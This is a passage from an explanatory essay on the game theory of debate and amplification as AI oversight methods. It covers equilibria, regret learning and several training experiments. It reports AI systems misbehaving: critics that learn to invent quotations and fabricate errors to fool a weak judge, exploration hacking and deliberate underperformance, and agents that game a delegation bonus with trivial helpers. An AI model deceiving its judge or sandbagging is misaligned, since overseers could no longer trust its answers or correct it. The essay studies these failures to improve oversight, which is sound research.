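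For example, suppose *X* can predict the person's final answer 90% of the time when its replies are detailed and 99% of the time when they are vague, because vague replies lead the person to a stock answer. If *X* takes its targets as given, it has no reason to switch from detailed replies to vague ones, but if it accounts for how its replies affect later targets, it prefers vague replies, like a Stackelberg leader that chooses a policy in anticipation of the response.

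Even without such planning, the process can converge to more than one policy. A policy *X* is a fixed point if a person consulting copies of *X* would give the same answers as *X*, so that Amplify(*X*) = *X*. Hubinger explains that training *X* to imitate Amplify(*X*) leads to a fixed point in the limit of unlimited data, model size and training time. This limit is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and amounts to a vast tree of people who consult one another. A reader commenting on Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird.

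### Taking a majority vote

A simple invented case has three fixed points. A question has two possible answers, and the person knows nothing about the subject, so they ask three independent copies of *X* and go with the majority. If each copy is right with probability *p*, all three are right with probability *p*³ and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore right with probability

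3*p*² − 2*p*³.

*X* learns to reproduce the person's answers, including how often they are right, so this becomes its new success rate. The rate stays the same if *p* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which we can rewrite as *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The starting point determines which one training approaches:

| Round | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
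| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 |

A success rate of exactly 1/2 stays the same from round to round, but each round multiplies a small difference from 1/2 by about 1.5. The other two fixed points, 0 and 1, attract nearby success rates. At both, *X* predicts its target perfectly, so the training error is zero whether *X* is always right or always wrong.

The fixed points are also equilibria of a game. Suppose each copy is a player that earns a reward for matching the majority of three other copies. Its best reply is the right answer if the others are right more than half the time, and the wrong answer if they are right less than half the time. It is therefore an equilibrium for every copy to be right, or for every copy to be wrong. Rare mistakes don't change the best reply, so both equilibria are trembling-hand perfect. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude either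 equilibrium, because the copies answer without seeing one another's answers.

Test-time reinforcement learning already trains models on their own majority votes. A model answers an unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. For questions with two possible answers, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a larger sample makes the vote more likely to match whichever answer the model favours, right or wrong. More copies of the model therefore make the vote less accurate when the model favours the wrong answer. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a majority of 3 is right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

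Wang and colleagues add that one generally can't identify a wrong majority without outside information, because the copies may agree as strongly on a wrong answer as on a right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a wrong majority makes that answer more common in the next round, and so more likely to win again. It also found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. This is a bad sign for amplification by voting, since amplification is meant to answer hard questions.

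Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose *X* starts with a success rate of 0.6 on 80% of questions and 0.4 on the rest. During training, its overall accuracy rises from 56% towards 80%, while its accuracy on the other 20% of questions falls towards zero.

### What removes the bad fixed points

The majority vote has a bad fixed point because the person contributes no information. Suppose instead that the person answers the question alone on a share *s* of occasions, and is right 70% of the time when they do. The new success rate is then

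0.7*s* + (1 − *s*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

With *s* = 0.1 there are still three fixed points, at about 9%, 44% and 97%, but with *s* = 0.5 there is only one, at about 80%. There is exactly one fixed point whenever *s* is above one third, because the slope of 3*p*² − 2*p*³ is never more than 1.5.

A unique fixed point can be worse than the person's unaided answers. If the person is right only 40% of the time when answering alone, the fixed point for *s* = 0.5 is about 32%, and training leads there from any start.

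A better way of breaking up the question can remove the bad fixed points without making the person answer alone. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the program for finding the shortest route through a network asks *X* the same question it has to answer, which is which point comes first on the route. It gets a second suggestion either by asking *X* again or by picking a neighbouring point at random, with equal probability. If both suggestions are neighbouring points, it asks how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one.

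In a simplified version, there are two neighbouring points, one of which is right, and *X* always gives distances correctly. If *X* picks the right point with probability *p*, the second suggestion is right with probability *p*/2 + 1/4. The program fails only if both suggestions are wrong, so the new success rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)(3/4 − *p*/2).

The only fixed point between 0 and 1 is *p* = 1. Even if *X* starts by always picking the wrong point, its success rate rises to 25%, 53%, 77% and 92% over the next four rounds. Like the majority vote, this program combines *X*'s own suggestions, but it also tries alternatives that *X* didn't suggest and can recognise the better one. In the real task the distances also come from *X*, so they have to become accurate too. They can, because the program looks up for itself whether two points are neighbours.

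Slowing down the helpers, by contrast, leaves the fixed points where they are, because a policy that reproduces itself does so however quickly the helpers update. Christiano and colleagues slowed these copies by having them use an average of *X*'s recent weights, taken over about 1,000 batches of training data, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

A system can also affect its own target by grading itself. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained a single model to break up tasks, solve the parts and write the criteria for scoring each part. They argue that if the model were rewarded for writing criteria based on success on the whole task, its criteria and solutions could adapt to each other, raising the scores without improving the work. Their method fixes the criteria before a helper starts and trains the model to write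 criteria that rank attempts in the same order as an outside check does.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on TextWorld-Sync, a set of text-based coordination tasks. The success rate was 51.1% when the model scored its helpers with criteria it had not learned to write, and 60.3% when it had learned to write them. In a separate set of crafting tasks, they added a reward for criteria that spread the scores out, whether or not the higher scores went to better attempts. The success rate fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. Both results support using outside checks, though they come from one small model in synthetic environments.

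### Helpers that share a reward

Christiano and colleagues thought copies of *X* would be easier to coordinate than human employees. Each copy trains only to solve the problem it receives, so nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". If every copy instead earns the same reward for the joint result, their interests still don't conflict, but they may fail to coordinate or may coordinate on the worse of two conventions.

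Suppose two helpers each measure part of a building, and the person adds their figures together. Each helper can report in metres or in feet. The person works more reliably in metres, and a mixture of units makes the total useless. Both helpers receive the payoff in the table:

| | Second helper uses metres | Second helper uses feet |
|---|---|---|
| First helper uses metres | 10 | 0 |
| First helper uses feet | 0 | 7 |

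When the helpers choose at the same time, there is a Nash equilibrium in which both use metres and another in which both use feet. If both use feet, a helper that switched to metres alone would reduce the payoff from 7 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each helper uses metres with probability 7/17 (about 41%), and the average payoff is only about 4.1.

Subgame perfection rules out none of the three equilibria, because neither choice can be solved without the other. All three are also trembling-hand perfect. For example, feet remain the better choice as long as the other helper uses metres less than 41% of the time, so occasional mistakes don't rule out feet.

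The order of moves matters. If the second helper sees the first helper's report before choosing its units, it does best to use the same ones. Anticipating this, the first helper chooses metres, and both get 10. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which both use feet, with the second helper's strategy being to use feet whatever the first does. Subgame perfection excludes it, because after a report in metres the second helper would get 0 by using feet and 10 by using metres.

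The person can also remove the problem by asking for metres. Gandhi and colleagues' system allows this, since an agent that creates a helper can specify the form of the result. But an instruction can settle only the conventions that somebody has thought of, and helpers may have to coordinate on many others, such as what to leave out of a summary or how much confidence "probably" conveys.

The single-agent diagram treats the two helpers as one model that chooses its whole policy to maximise the joint payoff. That model's best policy is to use metres in both places, so using feet is a mistake. Feet are still an equilibrium in the team diagram, because each helper there takes the other's policy as fixed. Which diagram better predicts the model's behaviour depends on whether training can change both helpers' policies together.

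### Who gets credit for a joint result

A shared reward also gives helpers little guidance when their reports don't affect the result. If the main agent ignores a helper's reports, the helper earns the same reward whatever it writes, and if the reports carry no information, the main agent loses nothing by ignoring them. Uninformative reports and a main agent that ignores them therefore form an equilibrium, even though both agents want the same outcome. Debate has a similar equilibrium in which the judge ignores both debaters.

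Wu and colleagues studied a related problem in training. If a team answers correctly despite a misleading report, a shared reward reinforces the report. If the team fails despite a useful report, the shared reward discourages it. In their method, another model labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report then receives no penalty when the team fails, and a harmful one receives no credit when the team succeeds. They compared training methods on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require searching the web:

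| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Main agent only, helpers frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both, with shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Both, with credit adjusted by report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Joint training with shared credit made the reports worse than they were at the start, which fits the explanation. Freezing the helpers avoided that but lowered accuracy slightly more. The accuracy differences are only a few percentage points, and the model that labelled the reports could see the correct answers, which nobody would have for the questions amplification is meant to address.

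Gandhi and colleagues instead gave every agent a reward for its own subtask. They trained one model to act at every level of a tree of delegated tasks and tested it on crafting tasks in which a program could check each part. The success rate was 89% with separate rewards and 79% when every helper received the reward for the whole task. In longer training runs, the recursive system solved 96% of tasks overall, compared with 73% for a model trained to work alone. On the hardest tasks, the figures were 88% and 20%.

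Separate rewards can create conflicts that a shared reward doesn't. To encourage delegation, Gandhi and colleagues tried giving an agent a bonus of 0.4 for each helper that succeeded. An agent that solved its own task without help would earn 1, while one that failed its task but had five helpers succeed at trivial subtasks would earn 2. The trained agents launched many helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and their success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps.

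Basing the bonus on the proportion of helpers that succeeded, rather than the number, kept training stable. This removes the gain from adding ever more helpers, but an agent that can solve its task alone still earns 1.4 instead of 1 by creating one trivial subtask. Gandhi and colleagues used no bonus on the tasks where the model already delegated enough.

### Who has to find the right subquestions

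All of this assumes that somebody can break up the question well. In his comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah distinguished two versions of factored cognition:

- **Strong factored cognition:** for any question, a person can either answer it directly or break it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly.
- **Weak factored cognition:** for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of subquestions that a person can check. The person can verify the answers at the ends of the branches, and can verify every other answer given the answers below it. The person also never accepts a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

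The strong version requires the person to find the tree, while the weak version requires only that the tree exist. Suppose a proof depends on three intermediate results, and a mathematician could check each step but would have to pick each result from 1,000 candidates. The weak version holds for this proof, but the strong version holds only if the mathematician can search up to a billion combinations. Shah noted that whether the weak version implies the strong one depends on how much computation one allows.

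Amplification needs the strong version, because the person's own choice of subquestions produces the training signal. The weak version is enough for debate if the debaters can find the tree. Shah described the assumption that they find it as equivalent to assuming that training reaches the game's only equilibrium.

Debate therefore requires less of the person but more of the training process. The debate also has to be long enough to reach the end of a branch, and Shah doubted that every question has a tree short enough for a debate of fixed length. With frozen helpers, amplification doesn't depend on which equilibrium the systems reach, but it can fail on a question because the person doesn't know what to ask.

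Christiano and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently advanced *X* could eventually help to choose the subquestions too. If it learned this by imitating the person, it would tend to find only the kinds of subquestions that the person would. Lyu and colleagues used a reward instead. When the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns credit in proportion to the share of the lowest-level subtasks that came from it. Adding this reward raised the success rate on TextWorld-Sync from 60.3% to 65.1%, but barely changed it on the crafting tasks (74.8% to 74.3%). The reward requires a program that can check whether the whole task succeeded, and amplification is meant for questions where no such check exists.

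## Which equilibrium training reaches

Solving a game identifies its equilibria, but AI agents have to reach one through training, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever has recently earned reward. Training may lead to one equilibrium or another, or to none, and the result need not satisfy any refinement an analyst might impose.

### What learners with low regret reach

The main theory about this concerns regret. A player's external regret is how much more it would have earned over many rounds by playing the best single action throughout. Some learning algorithms guarantee that average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the opponent does. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) summarises what follows when every player uses such an algorithm.

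In a zero-sum game, the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose each player's average regret is at most ε and the first player's average payoff is *u*. No fixed policy would have earned the first player more than *u* + ε against the second player's average policy. No fixed policy for the second player would have held the first player's average policy below *u* − ε. If both play their average policies, the first player therefore gets at least *u* − ε and could gain at most 2ε by switching. The same argument applies to the second player.

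However, this result covers average play, and current play can go round in circles. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each makes the best reply to the other's previous move:

| Round | First player | Second player | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | First |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | Second |
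| 3 | Tails | Tails | First |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | Second |

Round 5 repeats round 1. Over the cycle, both players show heads half the time, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither has any regret, because showing the same side every time would also have won half the rounds. But in every round the loser would have won by showing the other side, so play never settles. Developers usually keep the latest version of a model, but to use the average policy, they would have to store many versions and pick one at random for each debate.

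Low regret also does not refine the equilibrium. If the adviser in the earlier example never lies, the reviewer has no regret whether it would rebut every lie or only two in seven. In feature debate, a debater that always gives the most inaccurate answer in the optimal interval has no regret either.

When rewards are not opposed, the guarantee is weaker, and players with low external regret reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium on average. They reach a correlated equilibrium if they also have low internal regret, meaning that none of them would have gained by switching from one action to another every time they used the first. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices can depend on a shared signal, as drivers' choices depend on a traffic light, and nobody gains by disobeying the signal they receive. The coarse version only rules out gains from deciding, before seeing the signal,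 to ignore it. In debate with running scores, the players could follow honest play on even-numbered questions and its mirror image on odd-numbered ones. Neither player would have any regret, even though half of the opening statements would be false.

### Debates with very many strategies

Standard algorithms track every available strategy, which is impossible in a debate. Hazan (2023), in the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, put the number of strategies at perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the full version of the joint work presented in that talk, studies what becomes possible if an AI model can act as an oracle that takes the opponent's past play and returns the best reply to it.

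Even with an exact oracle, a player that always makes the best reply to past play is predictable. In matching pennies, an opponent could anticipate its next move and win every round. Adding random noise to the payoffs before the oracle chooses a strategy prevents this, and total regret over *T* rounds then grows roughly as √(*T* ln *N*), where *N* is the number of strategies. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, ln *N* is only about 693, so average regret would fall to 0.01 after about 7 million debates, ignoring a constant factor.

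Controlling internal regret as well takes far more computation. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose calls the oracle at least *T* ln *T* times per round, which for 7 million debates is more than 100 million calls per debate. Hazan described it as "not yet practical". The assumption that a model can find the best reply at all is a bigger problem. Obfuscated arguments defeat debate because neither debater can find the reply that would win, and assuming an oracle ignores that difficulty.

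Chen and colleagues also added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 about 100 reading-comprehension questions. Only the debaters could see the passage. The judge chose the correct answer more often when the experimenters randomised both the debaters' wording and the judge's feedback to them. This is weak evidence that noise helps the judge, since it was the best of three noisy variants and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.045). Nobody trained the debaters, so the experiment can't show where training leads.

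Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a small hidden set of *r* strategies always beats the rest, and their bound on regret depends on *r* instead of *N*. The bound grows as √(*T* *r*³ ln *r*), so even 100 good strategies could require about 46 billion rounds to reduce average regret to 0.01. Their example of such a set is grammatical, relevant arguments, which would include many well-written lies.

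Lechner and colleagues connect regret to the truth more directly, in their model of debaters who have to learn the judge's standard. The responder's regret excludes any debate in which the proposer gave the right answer with an argument that no reply could defeat, because the responder was bound to lose it. Every wrong answer occurs in one of the remaining debates, and one of the debaters loses each of those, so the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

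That bound assumes that the judge makes no errors. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which cooperating debaters who would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge can make a number proportional to *k* × *d* if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where all but *k* of the answers the learner sees are correct, the error rate eventually approaches the rate of corruption.

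### A test of prover-estimator debate

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds when play is very close to equilibrium, so it matters whether training can get that close. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first full test with language models, using questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long.

Each debate started from the claim that a particular option was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, and the estimator rated them. At the end, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) checked the last subclaim several times and ruled by majority vote. Both players began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Further runs used models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

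The estimator learned from labelled subclaims to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the true labels (0 or 1). The prover received rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for decompositions that led to correct answers. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model. Training with the smallest model lasted up to 100 iterations. The estimator was updated every iteration and the prover every fifth, for at most 20 prover updates.

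Little changed during training. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the larger provers' rewards stayed near zero. The smallest prover's KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its behaviour had moved, was almost flat. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations and showed no clearer progress.

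A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator's probabilities were all near 50%, although it had access to the passage. The estimator also gains little from learning general tendencies. If 60% of subclaims are true, always predicting 60% gives a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. To do much better, it must distinguish true subclaims from false ones.

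Guan and Hou conclude that the players converged on degenerate strategies, which either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or carried no information. Their measurements support a weaker conclusion. The prover stayed close to its starting point rather than converging on a new strategy, and Guan and Hou acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. A small model might also give estimates near 50% before it has learned anything. In the theorem's game, such estimates would not last against a capable prover, which could pick a subclaim it knew to be true, say that 50% was too low, and gain half a point when the judge agreed.

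The experiment also differed from the theorem's assumptions in most respects:

| The theorem assumes | The experiment had |
|---|---|
| The prover commits first | An estimator that updated five times as often as the prover |
| The estimator loses whatever the prover gains | Separate rewards, with labelled subclaims for the estimator |
| Neither player can gain noticeably by changing policy | A prover that barely changed and an estimator that didn't steadily improve |
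| Stable decompositions for almost all questions | Subclaims that drifted away from the original claim |
| Correct rulings on the final subclaims | Noisy rulings by another model |

Only the first row is a reasonable match. The estimator failed to learn even though the labels should have made its task easier than it would be on questions people can't check. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not just to a lack of scale, but the small models and shallow debates make these explanations hard to separate. They recommend making the final rulings reliable first, then training the estimator on a fixed set of subclaims, and only then letting the two players adapt to each other.

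### Training runs that worked

Kenton and colleagues succeeded with a much more capable model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and a simpler game, in which a solver and a critic argue over the solution to a mathematics problem. A weaker model with fixed weights judged them. Over training, the solver became more accurate and mostly remained so, and the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

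Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training, because the win rate can stay steady while both players are changing. Later critics did better against a given solver for roughly the first 25% of training, and later solvers did better against a given critic for roughly the first 40%. After those points, neither player improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. In a cycle like the one in matching pennies, each new version would beat its opponent's recent versions, so the lack of consistent improvement is reasonable evidence against fast cycles.

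It is weaker evidence of equilibrium, which requires that no available policy would do better, including policies that training never tried. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a frozen solver, using correct labels. The critic learned to recognise wrong answers but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. The critic in the main experiment may therefore have stopped improving before it found its best policy.

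The critic's learned behaviour fits the earlier example of the reviewer, which attacks true answers in every Nash equilibrium. Training led to the same behaviour whether the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against every solution. In both cases, the critic rarely conceded and often complained about ambiguous wording when it had no better objection.

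It is less clear whether the critic has to learn at all. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions without a critic made them more persuasive and less accurate. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but also selecting the best critiques made no measurable difference. By contrast, in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic.

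These results are compatible if a solver needs long training to find a fixed critic's blind spots. Selection can only pick from what a model already produces, and Arcadia Alignment usually kept the best of ten samples. Its main experiments also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

Other successes are weaker evidence of which equilibrium debaters reach. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report the result its title states, but the experimenters assigned each debater a side, so the debaters never chose whether to defend the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) improved models at debating and at solving problems alone, but its rewards came from checking answers, so a false answer could not earn the same reward as a true one. In another experiment, which Kenton and colleagues contrast with their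 own, the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms.

### Arguing that a trained system is honest

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate training. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The argument makes four claims:

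1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent's remaining mistakes can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is about every approximate equilibrium, so if it holds, the developer doesn't need to know which one training reached. The theorem for prover-estimator debate has this form, but the approximation has to be extremely close. Equilibria like the tie in feature debate and the mirror image in running-score debate would make the claim false.

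To support it, the sketch compares debate with an exhaustive process that would explore every argument and counterargument, with simulated human judges ruling on every branch. A developer would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same results as this process, and evidence that the process usually reaches the truth. Trial debates on questions with known answers could test the judges, though success in mathematics might not carry over to other subjects. Even the exhaustive process could go wrong if a debater used the same word in different senses in different subclaims, since the judges see only the ends of the branches. The sketch does not yet include evidence that small errors would leave the results unchanged.

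The first claim needs three kinds of support. A proof could show that models of realistic size can play an approximate equilibrium. Diminishing returns from further training and reasonable-looking outputs would suggest that training has reached a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by slightly changing its policy. The developer would then have to show that larger changes wouldn't help either. For example, a critic might win 30% of its debates with vague objections and do slightly worse with any small variation on them, even though it would win 60% by checking the calculations.

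The evidence for this last step is thin. The sketch notes that efficient algorithms exist for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. It names exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn high reward, as the main obstacle, but calls this judgement "mostly a hunch". Training could also get stuck without exploration hacking.

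Reward can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If a critic would try a winning rebuttal once in a million debates and training lasts for 100,000, the rebuttal has less than a 10% chance of ever appearing. Lechner and colleagues give a small example of how this can protect a false answer. A proposer has to find the right combination of two possible answers and two possible arguments. It tries combinations at random and keeps any that wins. A responder that always challenges the answer defeats every wrong combination, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If the responder never challenges the answer, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the proposer starts with both the wrong answer and the wrong argument, wins, and repeats the false answer forever. This is not an equilibrium, because the responder would win by objecting.

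In small-scale tests, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates both slowed the training away of deliberate underperformance.

The sketch proposes, as one check, freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her reward falls, Bob had been missing something. If it doesn't, the result is reassuring only if Bob has explored, since a Bob that avoids exploring would produce the same result. The check would be more informative with a fresh opponent or a less capable model that the developer trusts. The sketch suggests sampling many attempts from a trusted model to estimate how much reward a debater is missing, but it acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to guarantee adequate exploration.

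### What could favour honest play

If true rebuttals are easier to find than false ones, this can decide the outcome of training even when perfect players would have several equilibria. In running-score debate with a 20% chance of stopping after each turn, a rebuttal raises a player's expected score only if the opponent would rebut it less than 62.5% of the time. Suppose one model plays both sides and at first rebuts 50% of false statements and 30% of true ones. A true rebuttal then gains 1 − 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.52 points on average, and a false one gains 1 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.20.

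If training makes each kind of rebuttal more common in proportion to the points it earns, true rebuttals spread faster. Once the model rebuts more than 62.5% of false statements, false rebuttals lose points and disappear, which leaves honest play. If the starting figures for true and false rebuttals were swapped, the same process would eliminate true rebuttals and leave dishonest play.

The evidence on which kind is easier to find is mixed, and the answer depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed the critic, so false rebuttals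 were evidently easy to find in that setting.

The starting point mattered less for the solver. When Kenton and colleagues instructed it to give wrong answers, training overcame the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept fabricating errors, presumably because the fabrications still won debates. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test, and dishonesty that a model has learned through training could be harder to remove.

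A debater's early opponents could also influence which equilibrium it reaches. In running-score debate, the best reply to an honest opponent is to play honestly, and the best reply to an opponent that follows the mirror image is to follow it too.

Developers can choose those opponents. Buzaglo and colleagues describe a family of methods in which each player keeps a list of strategies and repeatedly adds best replies, so that it doesn't adapt only to its latest opponent. Including some opponents that lie would also keep the reviewer trained to catch lies. If 5% of the answers it reviews are lies, it loses 3.5 percentage points on average by letting them all pass, whereas it loses nothing if every answer is truthful. These deliberate lies have the same effect as the small mistakes in trembling-hand perfection, and they too leave ties unbroken when mistakes don't favour the truth.

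A larger share of honest opponents can make honest play the best reply. In the running-score example, suppose every opponent follows either honest play or its mirror image. If more than 62.5% are honest, a false rebuttal loses points on average and a true one gains them. Developers can be sure that opponents are honest only on questions whose answers people can check, so this method depends on honest play carrying over to questions whose answers people can't check.

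## Whether debate and amplification still beat a single adviser

Debate could improve on a single adviser if the answers the judge accepts are true more often, or if the systems have less to gain from misleading the judge. It can achieve one without the other, as in the adviser-and-reviewer game, where adding the reviewer makes every accepted answer true but also creates an incentive for the reviewer to mislead the judge.

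### Worst, best and average outcomes

A ranking of two schemes is robust if the worst equilibrium of one is better than the best outcome of the other. Hammond and colleagues designed causal games to answer questions of this form, such as whether a change would raise an agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium. A best-case comparison uses only the best equilibrium of each scheme. An expected-case comparison averages over each scheme's equilibria, which requires a weight for each equilibrium.

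A single adviser can have a range of outcomes too, because several policies may earn it the same reward. If the judge accepts 80% of true answers and 80% of false ones, the adviser could give all true answers or all false ones. No scheme can be robustly better than this adviser, because the adviser's best outcome is perfect.

Feature debate shows how the three comparisons can disagree. In the earlier example, the correct answer is 0.4 and the debaters' optimal answers run from 0.3 to 0.7, so the error can be anything from 0 to 0.3. Suppose instead that a single adviser chooses both features to reveal and earns more the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. It can bring that belief to 0.25 by revealing no relevant features, to 0.7 by revealing one, or to 0.3 by revealing two, and then give exactly that answer. Its error is therefore 0.15, 0.3 or 0.1, respectively.

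Neither scheme is robustly better. Debate has a lower best-case error (0 against 0.1), and the worst-case errors are equal. If debaters choose at random from their interval and the adviser from its three answers, the average error is 0.125 for debate and 0.18 for the adviser. But an adviser that always said 0.3 would have an error of 0.1, so which scheme has the lower average error depends on how likely each answer is.

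### What the diagram leaves open

The single adviser's diagram and Everitt and colleagues' diagram of debate both contain a path from answer to judgement to reward, so both allow an incentive to mislead the judge. Debate adds arrows from the opponent's statements to the judgement, which can lower or raise the reward for lying, depending on probabilities that the diagram omits. Everitt and colleagues also caution that limited rationality and inputs that exploit an imperfect system are not prominent in this kind of analysis.

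Amplification with frozen helpers lacks this path, so the system can't gain by misleading the person, though its answers may still be false.

Complexity theory offers another way to compare the schemes without solving a game. Debate covers PSPACE, while a single adviser who can make only one statement covers NP. But in a table of protocols by Hammond and Adam-Day, a single prover that a verifier can question over many rounds also covers PSPACE. By this measure, debate has no advantage over an adviser whom the judge can cross-examine, if the judge can ask suitable random questions and check the replies. An algorithm may be able to do this more easily than a person.

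### The cases side by side

The table compares the main examples. Percentages are the share of accepted answers that are true, except in the rows about a judge who wants the truth, where they are the share of correct verdicts.

| Scheme | Solution concept | Outcomes | Single adviser | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, objector prepares in advance | Nash and its refinements | 100% | 50% | Debate robustly better |
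| Debate, reviewer replies | Nash and its refinements | 100% | 0% | Debate robustly better |
| Debate, rebuttals hurt true answers more | Nash and its refinements | 0% | 100% | Adviser robustly better |
| Feature debate | Nash and its refinements | Error of 0 to 0.3 | Error of 0.1 to 0.3 | No robust ranking |
| Debate with running scores | Nash and its refinements | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | No robust ranking |
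| Judge wants the truth, assertions only | Nash and its refinements | 60% | 60% | Equal |
| Judge wants the truth, checkable document | Nash | 60% to 100% | 60% | Debate never worse |
| Judge wants the truth, checkable document | Subgame perfect | 100% | 60% | Debate robustly better |
| Prover-estimator debate | Close to Stackelberg, prover leading | Over 95% | Depends on the judge | Debate better if the adviser is right at most 95% of the time |
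| Sensitivity protocol, stable arguments | Dominant strategies | 100% | Depends on the judge | Debate at least as good |
| Amplification, frozen helpers | Any | Depends on the person's method | Depends on the judge | Depends on both |
| Amplification by majority vote | Fixed points of training | 0%, 50% or 100% | 0% to 100% | No robust ranking |

The row for running scores assumes that the judge accepts any statement that nobody challenges, so a lone adviser has no reason to prefer the truth. The row for majority voting assumes that the person can't tell true answers from false ones.

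When the debaters can only make assertions, the judge is right 60% of the time in every Nash equilibrium, not just the one in which the judge ignores them. Suppose again that a claim is true 60% of the time and that one debater always argues for it and the other against it. For any fixed rule the judge uses to respond to statements, the debaters play the same zero-sum game whether the claim is true or false, because they can say the same things and want the same verdicts. That game has only one value, so in equilibrium the judge accepts true claims exactly as often as false ones. The judge is therefore right at most 60% of the time, and can always reach 60% by accepting every claim. The same reasoning applies to a single adviser who always argues for the claim.

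### When the solution concept decides

The answering debater is truthful in every Nash equilibrium if the judge is fixed, the debaters' rewards are opposed, both debaters can randomise freely, and every true answer is worth more than every false one. Changing the solution concept can change how debate compares with a single adviser only if one of these conditions fails.

In the checkable document example, the judge also has a payoff, so the players' rewards are not all opposed. A single adviser that argues for the claim never shows a document that would disprove it. Subgame perfection removes the equilibrium in which the judge would ignore the document, so debate goes from never being worse than a single adviser to being robustly better.

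Limits on randomising can have an even larger effect. In the earlier example, Alice hides a flaw in one half of an argument and Bob checks one half. Suppose she can instead tell the truth and win 60% of the time. A lone adviser, whose argument nobody checks, would lie. If both debaters can randomise, a lie wins only half the time, so Alice tells the truth. If neither can randomise, she still tells the truth when she commits first. When Bob commits first, she lies, and debate is no better than the lone adviser.

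Where true and false answers tie, as in feature debate, refinements can change the result without favouring the truth.

Anil and colleagues compared solution concepts for a game between one prover and a verifier, not for debate. They kept the players and rewards the same and varied who chooses a policy first and when the players learn the question, which gave eight versions of the game. A protocol that establishes true claims and never false ones is an equilibrium in only three versions. Every equilibrium is such a protocol in only two versions, and in both the verifier chooses its policy first. If the verifier learns the question before choosing its policy, it can choose a policy that gives the right answer without learning to check proofs.

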